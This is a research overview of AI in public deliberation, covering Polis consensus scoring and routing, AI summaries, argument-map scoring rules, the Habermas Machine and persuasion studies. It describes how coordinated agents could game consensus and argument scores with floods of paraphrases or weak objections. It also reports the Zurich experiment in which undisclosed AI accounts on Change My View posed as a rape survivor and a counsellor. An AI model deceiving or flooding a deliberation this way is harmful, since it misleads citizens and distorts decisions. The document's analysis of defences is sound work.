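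One proposed alternative to Polis's score takes every pair of people who approve of a statement and adds up how often the two differ on other statements. The 60 agents could not veto a statement under this measure, because rejecting it would not lower its score. They could still raise a rival statement's score by approving of it and voting differently from the human participants on other statements. In tests on French election data and Polis conversations, the new measures were much more robust to missing votes than Polis's score. The tests do not show how robust the measures are to hostile votes.

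Any such formula reflects a view of how much a united minority should be able to block. *Computing Consensus* (2026) makes the broader criticism that when the technologists behind Polis claim that AI can save democracy, they also produce a particular idea of what democracy is.

### Which statements people see

Polis chooses the next statement at random, but with unequal odds. The Computational Democracy Project's *Comment Routing* lists what raises them: a statement is new, helps to place people on the map, seems likely to foster consensus, or rarely gets a pass. The weight is:

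priority = [agree rate × (1 − pass rate) × (1 + extremity) × (1 + 2^(3 − votes/5))]²

Extremity measures how far from the centre of the map a participant would sit if they agreed with that statement and voted on nothing else. The last factor is the bonus for new statements, which starts at 9 and falls towards 1 as votes come in.

The formula strongly favours statements that people agree with. Gelauff calculates that, for two statements of equal extremity with ten votes each, one that everyone accepted has 121 times the priority of one that everyone rejected. Four out of five statements in his collection drew more agreement than disagreement, but he could not establish how much of this was due to the formula.

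He also warns that a few early passes can keep a statement out of sight for a long time. A small number of agents could exploit this without forming a group. Polis automatically records the author as agreeing. If the next five voters pass, the statement has about 1/150 of the priority it would have if they had agreed, again at equal extremity. People who might have supported it may then never see it, and the final report will show only that it received very few votes.

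Outsiders can't easily tell whether the routing works as described. From March 2025 to July 2026, a bug gave every statement roughly the same chance of being shown. Gelauff could identify the bug because the source code is public. He recommends that platforms record which statements each participant saw and the odds of being shown at the time, which would also help anyone investigating an attack.

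### Machine-written statements and machine moderation

Polis was originally designed without language models. In *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* (2023), Small, Vendrov and colleagues from the Computational Democracy Project and the AI company Anthropic examined where they might help. They tested Anthropic's model Claude mainly on the records of a 2018 conversation in Bowling Green, Kentucky, in which about 2,000 of the town's 65,000 residents took part. They considered grouping statements by topic the safest use and predicting votes among the riskiest.

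Seed statements are influential because about nine in ten participants only vote. In Gelauff's collection, the median organiser wrote 23 seeds. A majority agreed with 70% of the seeds, compared with 84% of the statements participants wrote, so organisers were evidently willing to include contentious ones. Small and colleagues suggest that a model could draft seeds from social media and archives of public debate. This would add arguments the organiser had not thought of, but also whatever organised campaigns had posted there.

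A model could also write new statements during the conversation to test for common ground. When Claude tried this with the Bowling Green data, one of its statements was "we all want a safe, supportive and thriving community". Small and colleagues did not put Claude's statements to a vote, but this one would probably score very well on group-informed consensus while giving a town council nothing to act on. The Taiwanese agreement on liability insurance was useful because somebody could have opposed it. Later work on generative social choice, which combines machine-written statements with voting theory, addresses which statements to choose.

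People may vote differently on a statement if they know a machine wrote it. Small and colleagues therefore propose telling participants at the start that some statements are machine-written, and revealing which ones only after they have voted. This keeps votes on human-written and machine-written statements comparable without hiding the use of a machine.

Moderators already have more influence than participants may realise. In Gelauff's data, they rejected about 45% of participants' statements, and Polis does not tell people when their statements are rejected. Small and colleagues saw moderators remove reasonable statements that challenged the premise of the question. They came to think that moderators should remove only abuse, and that a model should flag possibly abusive statements for a person to check. All other statements would go straight to a vote.

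Near-duplicate statements distort Polis's opinion map. Principal component analysis finds votes that move together, so twenty versions of one opinion pull the map towards that issue. Small and colleagues recognised that someone could use this to entrench a divisive issue and crowd out new ideas. The danger is much greater now that an agent can write twenty paraphrases in seconds than when people had to type them. Small and colleagues propose giving each statement less weight the more it resembles others. They would measure resemblance by turning statements into lists of numbers, but in their tests a statement and its opposite produced almost identical lists, so the software would also have to use the votes.

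They also had Claude vote on the Bowling Green statements, and its votes were closer to those of the more socially progressive of the two groups. This does not prove that its summaries or moderation would favour that group, but an organiser can easily repeat the test with any model before letting it draft or screen anything.

### Predicted votes

In a large Polis conversation, more than 90% of the table of participants' votes on statements can be empty. Small and colleagues gave a language model a participant's earlier votes and asked whether that person would agree with another statement. In most cases the model was at least 90% confident. Its probabilities were almost perfectly calibrated, so when it gave a 90% chance of agreement, people had agreed about 90% of the time. Polis could use such predictions to show people the statements on which their views are hardest to predict.

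Counting the predictions as votes could misrepresent some participants even if the model is well calibrated, because calibration describes an average. If a well-calibrated model makes 1,000 predictions at 90% confidence, about 100 will be wrong, and those errors may fall mostly on the same people. Small and colleagues expect the errors to concentrate on participants whose views don't fit the usual ideological combinations. Those participants are often the ones who make an opinion map useful, because a pollster could have guessed the others' views.

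Predicted votes also make a result appear to rest on more evidence than it does. Suppose only 10 members of a 100-person group have voted on a statement and 8 agreed, so the group's term in the consensus score is 9/12, or 0.75. If the software adds 90 predicted votes and 72 of them agree, the term becomes 81/102, or 0.79. The result then appears to reflect the views of 100 people, although only 10 have voted. Polis already fills in missing votes with averages, but it uses them to draw the map and doesn't count them as support.

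A person who votes on a statement has at least had the chance to think about it. They may change their mind, pass because the wording is unclear, or write a better version. Predicting their vote from earlier votes means assuming that they would follow the same pattern, although deliberation is supposed to let people depart from it.

Small and colleagues propose showing predicted vote tallies only next to the real ones or with margins of error. They wrote that replacing whole groups of people with simulations would be "catastrophic for deliberation at scale". Their own result shows why organisers might be tempted to do this, since a well-calibrated model could produce a full table of votes without waiting for people to vote.

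### Do summaries drop minority views?

Turning the results of a Polis conversation into something a mayor can use takes dozens of hours of skilled work. Claude's early summaries of the Bowling Green data were vague. In one, Claude wrote that a group disagreed with comments on the opioid crisis but didn't specify the group's position. A later version that could process all the statements at once did better. It wrote, for example, that one group preferred to treat addiction as a health problem and the other wanted harsher sentences for drug users. Small and colleagues recommend that summaries cite the statements they are based on and that participants be asked to correct them. They also built a tool that scores how well a summary covers each statement, so an editor can see what is missing.

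The largest later test is *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025). The researchers collected 3,000 written opinions from Americans on ten questions and had language models summarise them. Another 4,500 people wrote their own opinion and rated how well a summary represented it. The researchers then trained a small model to imitate these ratings and used it to judge summaries written by 18 language models.

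To study minority views, the researchers gathered 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI changes people's lives, and asked the writers whether they thought their opinion differed from most people's. On a scale from 0 to 1, summaries scored lower at representing the writers who said yes, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. The researchers also used software to pick out opinions with unusual content, for which the average gaps were 0.03 and 0.04. Randomly chosen opinions showed a gap of at most 0.002, so group size does not explain the result. For comparison, the overall scores of the best and worst models differed by only 0.07.

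The direction of this finding is more certain than its size. The judge's scores correlated at 0.48 with people's ratings, which is moderate, though much better than the language models the researchers tried as judges. Part of the gap is also unavoidable, because a summary of 1,000 opinions can leave some out without harm, such as one from a person who used AI to help ferment kombucha. The measure counts that omission the same as leaving out an uncommon objection to a tariff, which could matter a great deal. The models dated from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

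Polis offers some protection here, because a model can summarise each opinion group separately. A minority that the clustering has found then gets its own paragraph, however small it is, but a minority inside a larger group does not. Tessler and colleagues warn that tools built on short statements and votes may miss the reasoning behind people's views. If participants had no room to write their reasons, a summary can't recover them.

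### Bowling Green, 2025

In 2025 Bowling Green held a second, much larger conversation. Warren County, which includes the city, had about 150,000 people at the end of that year and expects 233,000 by 2050. The county asked residents what the area should become. According to the official report, *We Asked. You answered*, 7,890 people cast 1,034,868 votes between 14 February and 17 March. *Reimagining the Town Hall Meeting for the AI Age*, by Jigsaw, the Google unit that helped run the project, puts the number of ideas at 3,940.

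These totals average about 131 votes per person and 263 per idea, so the average participant voted on about 3% of the ideas. About 5% of the county's residents took part. Accounts of the project often say one in ten, but that figure uses the population of the city, and the conversation was open to the whole county. The turnout was still very good. Doug Gorman, the county's elected leader, told PBS that an ordinary town hall meeting draws 23 people, 20 of them unhappy. However, participants chose themselves, and the organisers stored no demographic data, so nobody can check how closely the participants resembled the county's population.

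Residents wrote the ideas, volunteers screened out duplicates and abuse, and residents voted. Apolitical reports that Jigsaw's Sensemaker, which runs on Google's Gemini model, processed the results only after voting had closed, in its first large-scale use in a live public consultation. It sorted the ideas into 12 topics and 70 subtopics, measured agreement and wrote summaries. Jigsaw describes this as minutes of work instead of months. Apolitical estimates that doing it by hand would take days or weeks, which is closer to the dozens of hours that Polis's own developers give for a typical conversation.

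The official report marks its machine-written summaries with an asterisk and tells readers to verify conclusions before using them to make decisions. This warning was sensible, because the summary on housing reports calls for affordable homes, responsible regulation and solutions to homelessness without mentioning any disagreement. When planners went back to the votes in 2026, they found wide support for affordable housing but mixed opinions on rent regulation, mandates and tax-based measures. A council member who had read only the summary would have missed these disagreements, which were the most difficult part of the subject. The planners were able to find them because the organisers had published the full data.

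More than 80% of voters agreed with each of 2,370 ideas. In the Bowling Green Daily News' *What Could BG Be?*, Gorman singled out one of them, redeveloping the riverfront. This much agreement is encouraging, but most Polis statements attract more agreement than disagreement, and voters did not have to choose between redeveloping the riverfront and adding a bus route. Polis's developers acknowledge that it is poor at ranking priorities, which a county with a limited budget needs to do.

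People made those choices later. Volunteers in eight groups reviewed the ideas alongside their own discussions, and a local consulting firm combined their recommendations. BG 2050's *BG2050 Strategic Plan* (2026), which went to the county's governing body in April 2026, contains nine priority initiatives. The first is a shared effort to tell the area's story, and riverfront development is part of one of the nine.

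The project also led to a national version, We the People. PBS's *What Could BG Be goes nationwide* reports that the organisers selected about 2,500 Americans at random, five from each congressional district, and balanced the sample by age, race, party and education.

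## AI agents in argument maps and debate forums

A Polis vote can show that a resident opposes rent regulation, but not why. Argument maps and debate forums collect the reasons and let participants answer each other. An agent can do more in these formats because it can object to other people's claims, defend its own, and continue arguing long after the other participants have stopped.

### How people build an argument map

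An argument map starts with a question, called an issue, such as whether a city should extend its night buses. Participants add possible answers, called positions, and attach arguments for or against a position or another argument. Facilitation agents such as D-Agree's sort an ordinary discussion into this structure after people have written it. On the Deliberatorium, which Mark Klein developed at MIT, participants do the sorting themselves. The Deliberatorium began as a tool for debating climate change, and in an early test about 200 students at the University of Naples used it to map a debate on biofuels.

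Kialo is simpler because participants only have to label each claim by hand as a pro or a con, as Alssadi, Alawaji and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluation of Alternative-Based Information Systems for Deliberative Polling using an Agentic Simulator*.

An argument map stays usable only if people keep each node to one point and post each point only once. If someone writes that night buses are expensive and that nobody rides them, a reply with passenger numbers answers only half of the node, and readers can't tell which half a rating refers to. If the same point appears in several nodes, the replies to it are scattered among them. Moderators have to enforce both rules by splitting, moving and merging posts, which is slow work.

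Even a careful moderator can't always settle whether an argument is a pro or a con because, as Alssadi and colleagues point out, this depends on the reader's values. For example, the prediction that night buses will bring more people into the city centre is a pro for someone who owns a bar there, but a con for someone who lives above the bar and wants to sleep.

### How software scores a map

Scores are optional in an argument map, but they can help an organiser with thousands of arguments see which claims have survived criticism. Scoring rules use two relations between arguments. An argument attacks another by giving a reason to reject it, and supports another by giving a reason to accept it. Each argument also has a base score between 0 and 1 for how convincing it is before its replies are considered. This score can come from participants' ratings, a model, or a default such as 0.5. The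 software scores the arguments that have no replies first, then works back towards the main claim.

DF-QuAD, short for "discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate", dates from 2016 and is still among the most popular rules of this kind, according to *Argumentation for Common Ground* (2026). *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* (2026) gives the full definition. The software first combines all the attacks on a claim into one force, A, and all the support for it into another, S, using the same formula for both:

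force = 1 − (1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × … × (1 − sₖ)

Here s₁ to sₖ are the strengths of the individual arguments, and the force is 0 if there are none. The software then compares the two forces:

- If A is larger, the claim's strength is base × (1 − (A − S)).
- If S is larger, it is base + (1 − base) × (S − A).
- If they are equal, the claim keeps its base score.

DF-QuAD is "discontinuity-free" because it fixes a fault in an older rule, QuAD, which *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (2025) describes. QuAD calculates one score from a claim's attacks and another from its support, and averages them if the claim has both. If attacks had reduced a claim's score from 0.5 to 0.016, adding one supporting argument with zero strength would raise it to 0.26. Under DF-QuAD, adding that argument would not change the score.

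DF-QuAD has a different weakness. Suppose a claim has a base score of 0.5 and attracts several attacks, each with a strength of 0.5, that nobody answers. Each one halves what is left of the claim:

| Unanswered attacks | Combined attack | Claim's strength under DF-QuAD | Under the quadratic energy model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 0.0625 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 0.969 | 0.016 | 0.07 |

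Five mediocre objections therefore reduce the claim's score almost to zero. The last column shows another popular rule, the quadratic model, which adds up the strengths of the attacks to get a total T and, if there is no support, divides the base score by 1 + T². This rule lowers the score less, especially when attacks are strong. *From User Preferences to Base Score Extraction Functions in Gradual Argumentation* (2026) notes that one attack with a strength close to 1 drives a claim's score almost to zero under DF-QuAD, whatever its base score. The same attack only roughly halves the score under the quadratic model. But under either rule, enough mediocre objections can still defeat the claim.

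This sensitivity is partly deliberate. *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (2024) uses DF-QuAD because people can contest its verdicts. Adding an attack can never strengthen the claim. In one example, a user changes the verdict from false to true by adding a single supporting argument. A person can correct a result with one good argument, and an agent can do the same repeatedly without tiring.

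Rebutting every attack takes as many arguments as the agent posted. If participants attach one rebuttal of strength 0.5 to each of the agent's five attacks, the strength of each attack falls to 0.25, but the claim's strength recovers only to 0.12. The agent can write five more objections in seconds, while a person may need an evening to answer them.

### Merging, caps and human ratings

The most direct defence is for a moderator to merge attacks that make the same point. If all five do, combining them into one node raises the claim's score back to 0.25. One rebuttal then raises it to 0.375, because people no longer have to answer the same objection five times.

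Merging requires recognising that two texts make the same argument, which a model can help with but can't reliably decide. Polis's developers found that software that compares texts as lists of numbers can rate a statement and its opposite as almost identical. A wrong merge can be worse than a duplicate because it may hide someone's separate objection under a more common one. A sensible arrangement is for a model to suggest merges and people to approve them, with the original wordings still visible.

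Merging does nothing against an agent that writes five different weak objections, but a cap on contributions helps. DirectDemocracyP2P, an open-source platform for petitions and group decisions, allows each voter one active argument per motion. With a cap of one attack per person on each claim, a single agent could lower the claim in the example only to 0.25. Five false accounts could still lower it to 0.016, so the cap depends on reliable identity checks. The cap would also let a transport engineer with three real objections to a claim raise only one of them.

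Organisers can also let people's ratings set the base scores. Kialo already asks readers to vote on how much impact each claim has. If human raters give each of the five attacks only 0.1, the claim falls from 0.5 to 0.30 rather than 0.016, which is still a large drop given that hardly anyone found the attacks convincing. New arguments could start at zero and count only once people have rated them, but an agent can overwhelm raters as easily as it can overwhelm the people writing rebuttals. Many arguments might then never count, just as many notes on Community Notes never get enough ratings to appear.

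The three defences work best together, and merging should come first because it reduces the number of arguments people have to rate and answer. Counting only the strongest attack would stop floods altogether, but five independent objections would then carry no more weight than one.

### Using a model to read the arguments

A model that turns ordinary posts into a map has to identify where each argument begins, who is making it, and what it attacks or supports. Errors directly affect the scores. Under DF-QuAD, a supporting argument of strength 0.5 raises a claim from 0.5 to 0.75. If the model mislabels that argument as an attack, the claim falls to 0.25.

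In a study of persuasion, *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) had a language model label the reasoning in 1,532 comments from an online debate forum, including eight types of cognitive bias, such as generalising from a few cases. At first, the model often confused describing a bias with showing one, so it flagged comments that criticised someone else's reasoning. It also marked the wrong passages and missed the significance of hedges such as "I think". After Jaidka and Ahmed rewrote the instructions, two human raters agreed with 95% and 96% of the bias labels. They call these figures an upper bound because they had used the same 400 examples to improve the instructions.

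Software that made the first of these mistakes while building an argument map would attribute arguments to people who had quoted them only to attack them. The later figures suggest that a model can avoid most such errors if people check its work and correct the instructions. This is a good reason to show authors how the software has classified their posts.

### Who chooses what people read

With 100,000 arguments on a map, most people will see only the few the platform shows them. In *Rules Before Oracles*, Syed, Zanker and Silaghi (2026) propose limits on language models in polls that lead to binding decisions. A model may help someone write an argument, for instance by labelling the reasons it contains, because the author can see and correct the labels before anyone else reads the post. But a published formula, not a model, must choose which arguments a voter sees, using only public records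 of who endorsed each argument and which arguments people have linked.

They set seven conditions for the formula:

- The same data and settings always produce the same list.
- An argument's score depends only on that argument and the ones it links to.
- The author's identity and reputation make no difference.
- The software does not read the text when it chooses.
- Anyone can reconstruct a past list from the archive.
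- Every score breaks down into parts that a voter can check and dispute.
- Each voter, and not the operator, controls the settings.

A ranking model trained on people's behaviour fails at least four of these, however accurate it is. Syed and colleagues compare such a model to an accurate vote count that nobody can audit. They make the same objection to AI mediators. They accept that an AI mediator can find more common ground than a human one, but argue that a binding process can't rely on reasoning that nobody can reconstruct.

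Their own formula scores an argument by adding the number of voters who cited it when they voted to a share of the endorsements of any argument it rebuts or reinforces. In their example of a poll on extending a night bus, 12 people endorse the argument that the extension would cost little because it would use existing vehicles. This argument rebuts an objection with 39 endorsements, which says that the subsidy would compete with school repairs. With the share set at one half, the rebuttal's score is 12 + 0.5 × 39 = 31.5. Voters drawn to the objection are therefore more likely to see the rebuttal.

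An agent could exploit this bonus by posting a new argument and linking it to the most popular argument for the extension. That argument has 46 endorsements, so the new post would score 23 at once with no endorsements of its own. Syed and colleagues therefore offer a setting that multiplies each link's bonus by the number of different people who made the link, divided by the number who have voted on that side. If 96 people had voted for the extension, the agent's bonus would drop from 23 to about 0.24.

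They tested the formula on simulated voters, typically 1,000 at a time, who each saw up to 20 arguments per side. The average list covered 80.6% of all the reasons anyone had written by the end of the poll. Software that could read the labels and pick for variety would have covered 83.7%, so not reading the arguments lowered coverage by about three percentage points (3.1 in the detailed results and 3.5 in the paper's summary). Most of the reasons voters missed had not been written yet when they voted, so no ranking method could have shown them.

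A loss of three points is small, but it was measured in polls that nobody was attacking. Syed and colleagues also simulated a coalition of a quarter of the voters who kept posting the same two reasons. Coverage fell to between 22% and 34% with plain links, depending on the set of runs, and to between 37% and 44% when the formula counted authors. A list drawn at random covered 44%. Software that could read the posts would have skipped the repeats, so a ban on reading probably reduces coverage much more during a flood than in normal use.

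The formula still put varied arguments nearer the top. With author counting on during the flood, the first five arguments covered 32% of the available reasons, compared with 19% for a random list, which matters because few people read all 20. The results describe only the mechanism, since the simulated voters never changed their minds. The tests also assumed that each voter had one verified account. Repetition caused about four-fifths of the damage, so using a model to help merge duplicates when people post them would address most of it without violating any of the seven conditions.

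### The Change My View experiment

Change My View is a Reddit forum with almost four million members. Users post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to any reply that leads them to reconsider, even in part. The moderators ban undisclosed AI, but between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich secretly ran 34 AI accounts there.

Their unpublished draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes how the accounts worked. Software picked out posts that a model could answer without recent news and assigned each one at random to one of three treatments. In the generic treatment, the models saw only the post. The personalised treatment also used the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model guessed from their last 100 posts and comments. The community-aligned treatment used a model that the researchers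 had trained on comments that had won deltas. For every reply, the software generated 16 drafts, and a model compared them in pairs until one was left. An account posted that draft, typically after about 15 minutes. A researcher checked every comment for harmful content.

| Type of reply | Share that won a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 18.0% | 13–25% |
| Generic | 16.8% | 12–23% |
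| Community aligned | 9.0% | 5–14% |
| Human comments | 2.7% | 2–3% |

The researchers told the moderators about the experiment on 17 March, after it had ended. The moderators complained to the university, waited for its reply, and informed the forum's members on 26 April in a post, *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025). They reported that the accounts had posed as a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse, and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. They also said the ethics commission had approved arguments based on values, but the researchers had switched to personalised arguments without consulting it.

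In their message to the moderators, the researchers argued that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules, and that disclosing their use of AI would have made the study unfeasible. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called it one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Sara Gilbert of Cornell University asked whether members could still trust that they were talking to people, and whether the forum could serve its purpose if they couldn't. The moderators noted that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum, without experimenting on the forum's members.

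Reddit banned the remaining accounts and made formal legal demands. The university formally warned the principal investigator and promised stricter reviews, but at first it defended publication, saying the findings were important and the risks minimal. Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries* reports that the university later said the lead researcher had left before the study began, so the researchers were responsible. Its ethics committee had called the plan "exceptionally challenging" and given the team non-binding advice to follow Reddit's rules and tell participants as much as possible. The researchers eventually apologised and decided not to publish, according to 404 Media's *Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers*.

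The draft's headline figure, that the AI was three to six times as persuasive as people, is weaker than it looks because the analysis covers only 478 of the 1,061 posts the accounts replied to, leaving out those that were later deleted. If the three treatments had roughly equal numbers of posts, the published rates imply about 70 deltas. Counting every deleted post as a failure would make that about 7% of all 1,061 posts, which is still above the human figure. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports 137 deltas for 1,783 comments, or about 8%, although that count may include follow-up replies.

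The comparison with people has a bigger problem, because the researchers randomised the type of AI reply but not whether a person or an AI replied. The human figure covers everyone who commented directly on a post, including people who quickly wrote a single sentence. The AI accounts replied early, to posts that suited them, with the best of 16 drafts. The researchers say their results held up when they allowed for timing, and that the personalised replies did better than 98% of experienced members, but other researchers can't check this properly from a short draft without the full data. The draft also gives no good evidence that profiling people helped, since personalised and generic replies did almost equally well.

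A delta also doesn't show whether a good argument or false testimony changed the user's mind. Reddit later let the moderators release the comments, which Jaidka and Ahmed studied. In 43% of them, the account claimed an identity, such as a profession or a personal history. About 65% appealed to experience and 75% to outside sources, whereas earlier research found that most human counter-arguments on the forum make no claim to authority. Someone who gave a delta to a supposed survivor may have been responding to an invented experience. The released comments don't show which model or treatment produced each one, so nobody can work out from them how much the lies contributed to persuasion.

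The experiment does show that undisclosed agents could argue in a closely moderated forum for four months and win deltas from its members. According to the draft, no user ever voiced a suspicion that the comments came from AI. However, the moderators could list only 13 accounts that were still active, because Reddit had already removed the others for breaking its terms of service, evidently after its systems flagged them.

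### Persuasion in controlled debates

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that AI can out-argue people. Members of the British public rated a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a randomly assigned person or AI who argued for it, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. These debaters had helped choose the issues, spent about eight hours preparing, and could win up to £1,000.

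The AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than the elite debaters and 8.2 points further than ordinary members of the public did. Many of the debaters then came back for about eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. After the coaching, the AI still moved opinions 4.1 points further than they did.

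Most of the AI's advantage came from how much it wrote and how quickly. The debaters averaged 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds to write them, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it was as persuasive as the coached debaters, who were some of the best in the world, but no more so. These were private, one-on-one conversations, though, and in a public forum other members can challenge a claim that the original poster would have let pass.

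In *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026) asked 527 Americans to argue about politics, either with a chatbot or alone in an essay. People who defended their own view against the chatbot moved further towards the other side than people who defended it in an essay, and they understood the other side's perspective better. Among people who had to argue against their own view, those who used the chatbot understood the other side less well than those who wrote alone, though a cooperative chatbot worked better than a combative one. Averaged over all versions, the chatbot did not reduce hostility between the two sides more than the essay did. However, only 58 people wrote essays, so the comparison could easily have missed a modest benefit.

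An agent could help on an argument map by supplying objections that nobody has raised, as long as it argues each side equally well, which it may not do. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) reports that models tended to favour the side their judge already leaned towards, and were more persuasive when defending positions they had favoured beforehand. But the arguments they made against their own leanings tended to be rated higher for quality. An organiser who wants an agent to fill in the thin side of a map should first test it on both sides, and have people judge whether its arguments are convincing as well as whether they are well made.

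Limits on length and speed are easier to introduce, since a forum can apply them to every account without identifying the agents. They would remove the advantage that Hackenburg and colleagues measured within a single conversation, but an operator would still benefit from being able to hold a thousand conversations at once.

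## AI-written consensus statements

An argument map can leave a city council with hundreds of linked claims and no text to adopt. An AI mediator can draft that text. Most of the current debate stems from the Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) presented in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. They named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who, in their summary, held that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree.

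### From five opinions to one statement

In the experiments, groups of about five people spent roughly 15 minutes on each question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. They never met or spoke to each other.

1. Each member had five minutes to write an opinion in private. The average opinion was 65 words long.
2. A language model read all the opinions and wrote 16 candidate statements.
3. A second, much smaller model predicted how each member would rank the 16 candidates, based on what that member had written. This is called a reward model.
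4. Software combined the predicted rankings with a voting rule, the Schulze method, and kept the winner. It repeated the process to get several finalists.
5. The members ranked the finalists themselves, and the same voting rule picked the group's favourite.
6. Each member privately wrote a critique of the favourite. The system used the critiques to produce revised statements, which the members ranked again.
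7. The members chose between the first winner and the revised one.

A simulated election therefore picks the finalists from candidate statements that nobody has seen, and the members then vote on the finalists. They can reject a bad finalist, but they can't vote for a good statement that the reward model wrongly predicted they would dislike.

The reward model learned from rankings that earlier participants had made. It gives each statement a score for each person, and the gap between two scores determines how likely that person is to prefer one statement to the other:

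probability of preferring A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

With equal scores the chance is 50%, and with a lead of one point it is 73%.

The researchers also removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues attribute most of the statements' approval to the simulated election, meaning the predictions and the voting rule together. Predicting what people will accept was evidently harder than writing fluent paragraphs. Their small reward model did better than a far larger general-purpose model not trained for the task. Both models are now old, so anyone building a mediator from a current chatbot should test its predictions against real votes.

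### How the Schulze method picks a winner

Suppose the system has three candidate statements on the voting age. Statement A supports voting at 16 in all elections, B supports trying it in local elections first, and C supports keeping the age at 18.

| Members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | A | B | C |
| Two | C | B | A |
| One | B | A | C |

The Schulze method compares the statements in pairs. B beats A by 3 to 2, because the two members who want C prefer B to A. B also beats C by 3 to 2, because the two who want A prefer B to C. B therefore wins, although only one member ranked it first. The ranked-choice rule used in many public elections would have eliminated B because the fewest members ranked it first, and A would then have beaten C by 3 to 2.

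Sometimes no statement beats all the others. In a group of nine, statement A might beat B by 7 to 2, B beat C by 6 to 3, and C beat A by 5 to 4. The Schulze method also counts indirect wins, which are only as strong as their weakest step. A wins here because it has the stronger win against both B and C. Its direct win over B has a strength of 7, while B's indirect win over A, through C, has a strength of 5. Its indirect win over C, through B, has a strength of 6, while C's direct win over A has a strength of 5.

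The rule also handles near-duplicates, which a language model produces easily. Suppose three of five members prefer X to Y, and the model writes X in three slightly different wordings. If each of the three ranks a different wording first, Y wins a count of first choices with two votes, against one for each version of X. Under the Schulze method, every version of X still beats Y by 3 to 2.

A small prediction error can change the result. If the reward model swapped the second and third choices of one member who wants C, A would beat B by 3 to 2 and win the simulated election. Tessler and colleagues warn that such errors may mostly affect people who write in non-standard English or struggle to put their views into words. They suggest letting members see and correct the predictions.

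Rankings are better than scores in that nobody gains by exaggerating how strongly they feel, but they can't register how much is at stake for each person. A member who would lose the only bus to work counts the same as each of the four who never take it. Spang and Coeckelbergh raise this objection in a letter to *Science*, "A Fair Habermas Machine Should Account for Unequal Stakes". The method also can't distinguish a real compromise from a platitude. If B had said only that young people's voices matter, it would still have won with the same five rankings.

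### Comparison with human mediators

The study involved 5,734 people in the UK. To compare the Habermas Machine with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and picked one member of each at random to mediate. These mediators received training and a bonus for each of their statements that the group preferred. The other members saw one statement from the mediator and one from the machine, and preferred the machine's in 56% of comparisons.

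This is a modest lead over amateurs. The figure is a share of comparisons, although *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) reports it as a share of participants. The test covered only first drafts, because the groups with human mediators had no critique round. A professional mediator who could ask questions and revise the text might do better. The machine's statements were also longer, averaging 126 words against 105, and people tended to rate longer statements higher. Members still agreed more with the machine's statements after the researchers controlled for length.

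Another 155 people, who had not taken part in the discussions, judged the machine's statements clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority's view. Their ratings did not differ significantly on whether a statement included the minority's view or summarised the opinions fairly, but the article's one-page summary lists "perceived fairness" among the machine's advantages. The closest support for this in the detailed results is that the judges less often thought the machine's statements expressed the writer's own opinion.

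Tessler and colleagues put more weight on speed. The machine wrote a statement in seconds, while the mediators took several minutes. This difference would matter far more with a hundred opinions than with five.

### What the critiques and the statements changed

The evidence for the critique round is stronger. Across three sets of groups totaling 1,692 people, members preferred the revised statement to the first one 64% to 68% of the time. They might have preferred it only because they had worked on it. To test this, the researchers had another 245 people write critiques and then rank new statements from a system that had received the critiques and from one that had not. People ranked the statements from the first system higher, so the critiques did improve the statements.

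The researchers also measured whether members moved closer together. The index of agreement they used is the percentage of a group on one side of the question minus the percentage on the other. A group split four to one scores 60, and a unanimous group scores 100. After the discussions, the index rose by about eight points on average. In a group of five, one person changing sides moves the index by 40 points, so the average rise is equivalent to one person switching in every five discussions. In one set of groups, the share of discussions that ended with everyone on the same side rose from 23% to 39%. In 60% of discussions, members said their view had not changed, and in 30% they said it had moved towards the group's.

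As a control, 372 people read and rated each other's opinions without any group statement, and their agreement did not change. This suggests that seeing other people's views was not enough to increase agreement. But the control also left out the critique round, and participants couldn't reply to each other, so it doesn't show that the machine does better than a conversation. Opinions converged in a similar way in discussions where the human mediator's statement won, which suggests that the effect may come from mediation in general and not require a machine.

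### Majorities and minorities

Members disagreed at the start of 77% of the discussions. To see how well the statements reflected each side, the researchers turned each text into a list of numbers and measured where it fell on a line between a plain "no" and a plain "yes". They then calculated how much weight the minority's opinions had in the group statement. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average. Their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements, exactly in proportion to their share of the group, and 0.36 after the critiques.

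On a line where the minority's opinions sit at 0 and the majority's at 1, the statement would have moved from 0.71 to 0.64. This small shift towards the minority makes sense, since people who dislike a first draft would have more to criticise. However, the measure records only a text's position, not whether the minority's reasons appear in it. A statement could also move towards the middle by becoming vaguer. The measure is rough even for position, since it accounted for about 41% of the variation in how people had rated their own stance.

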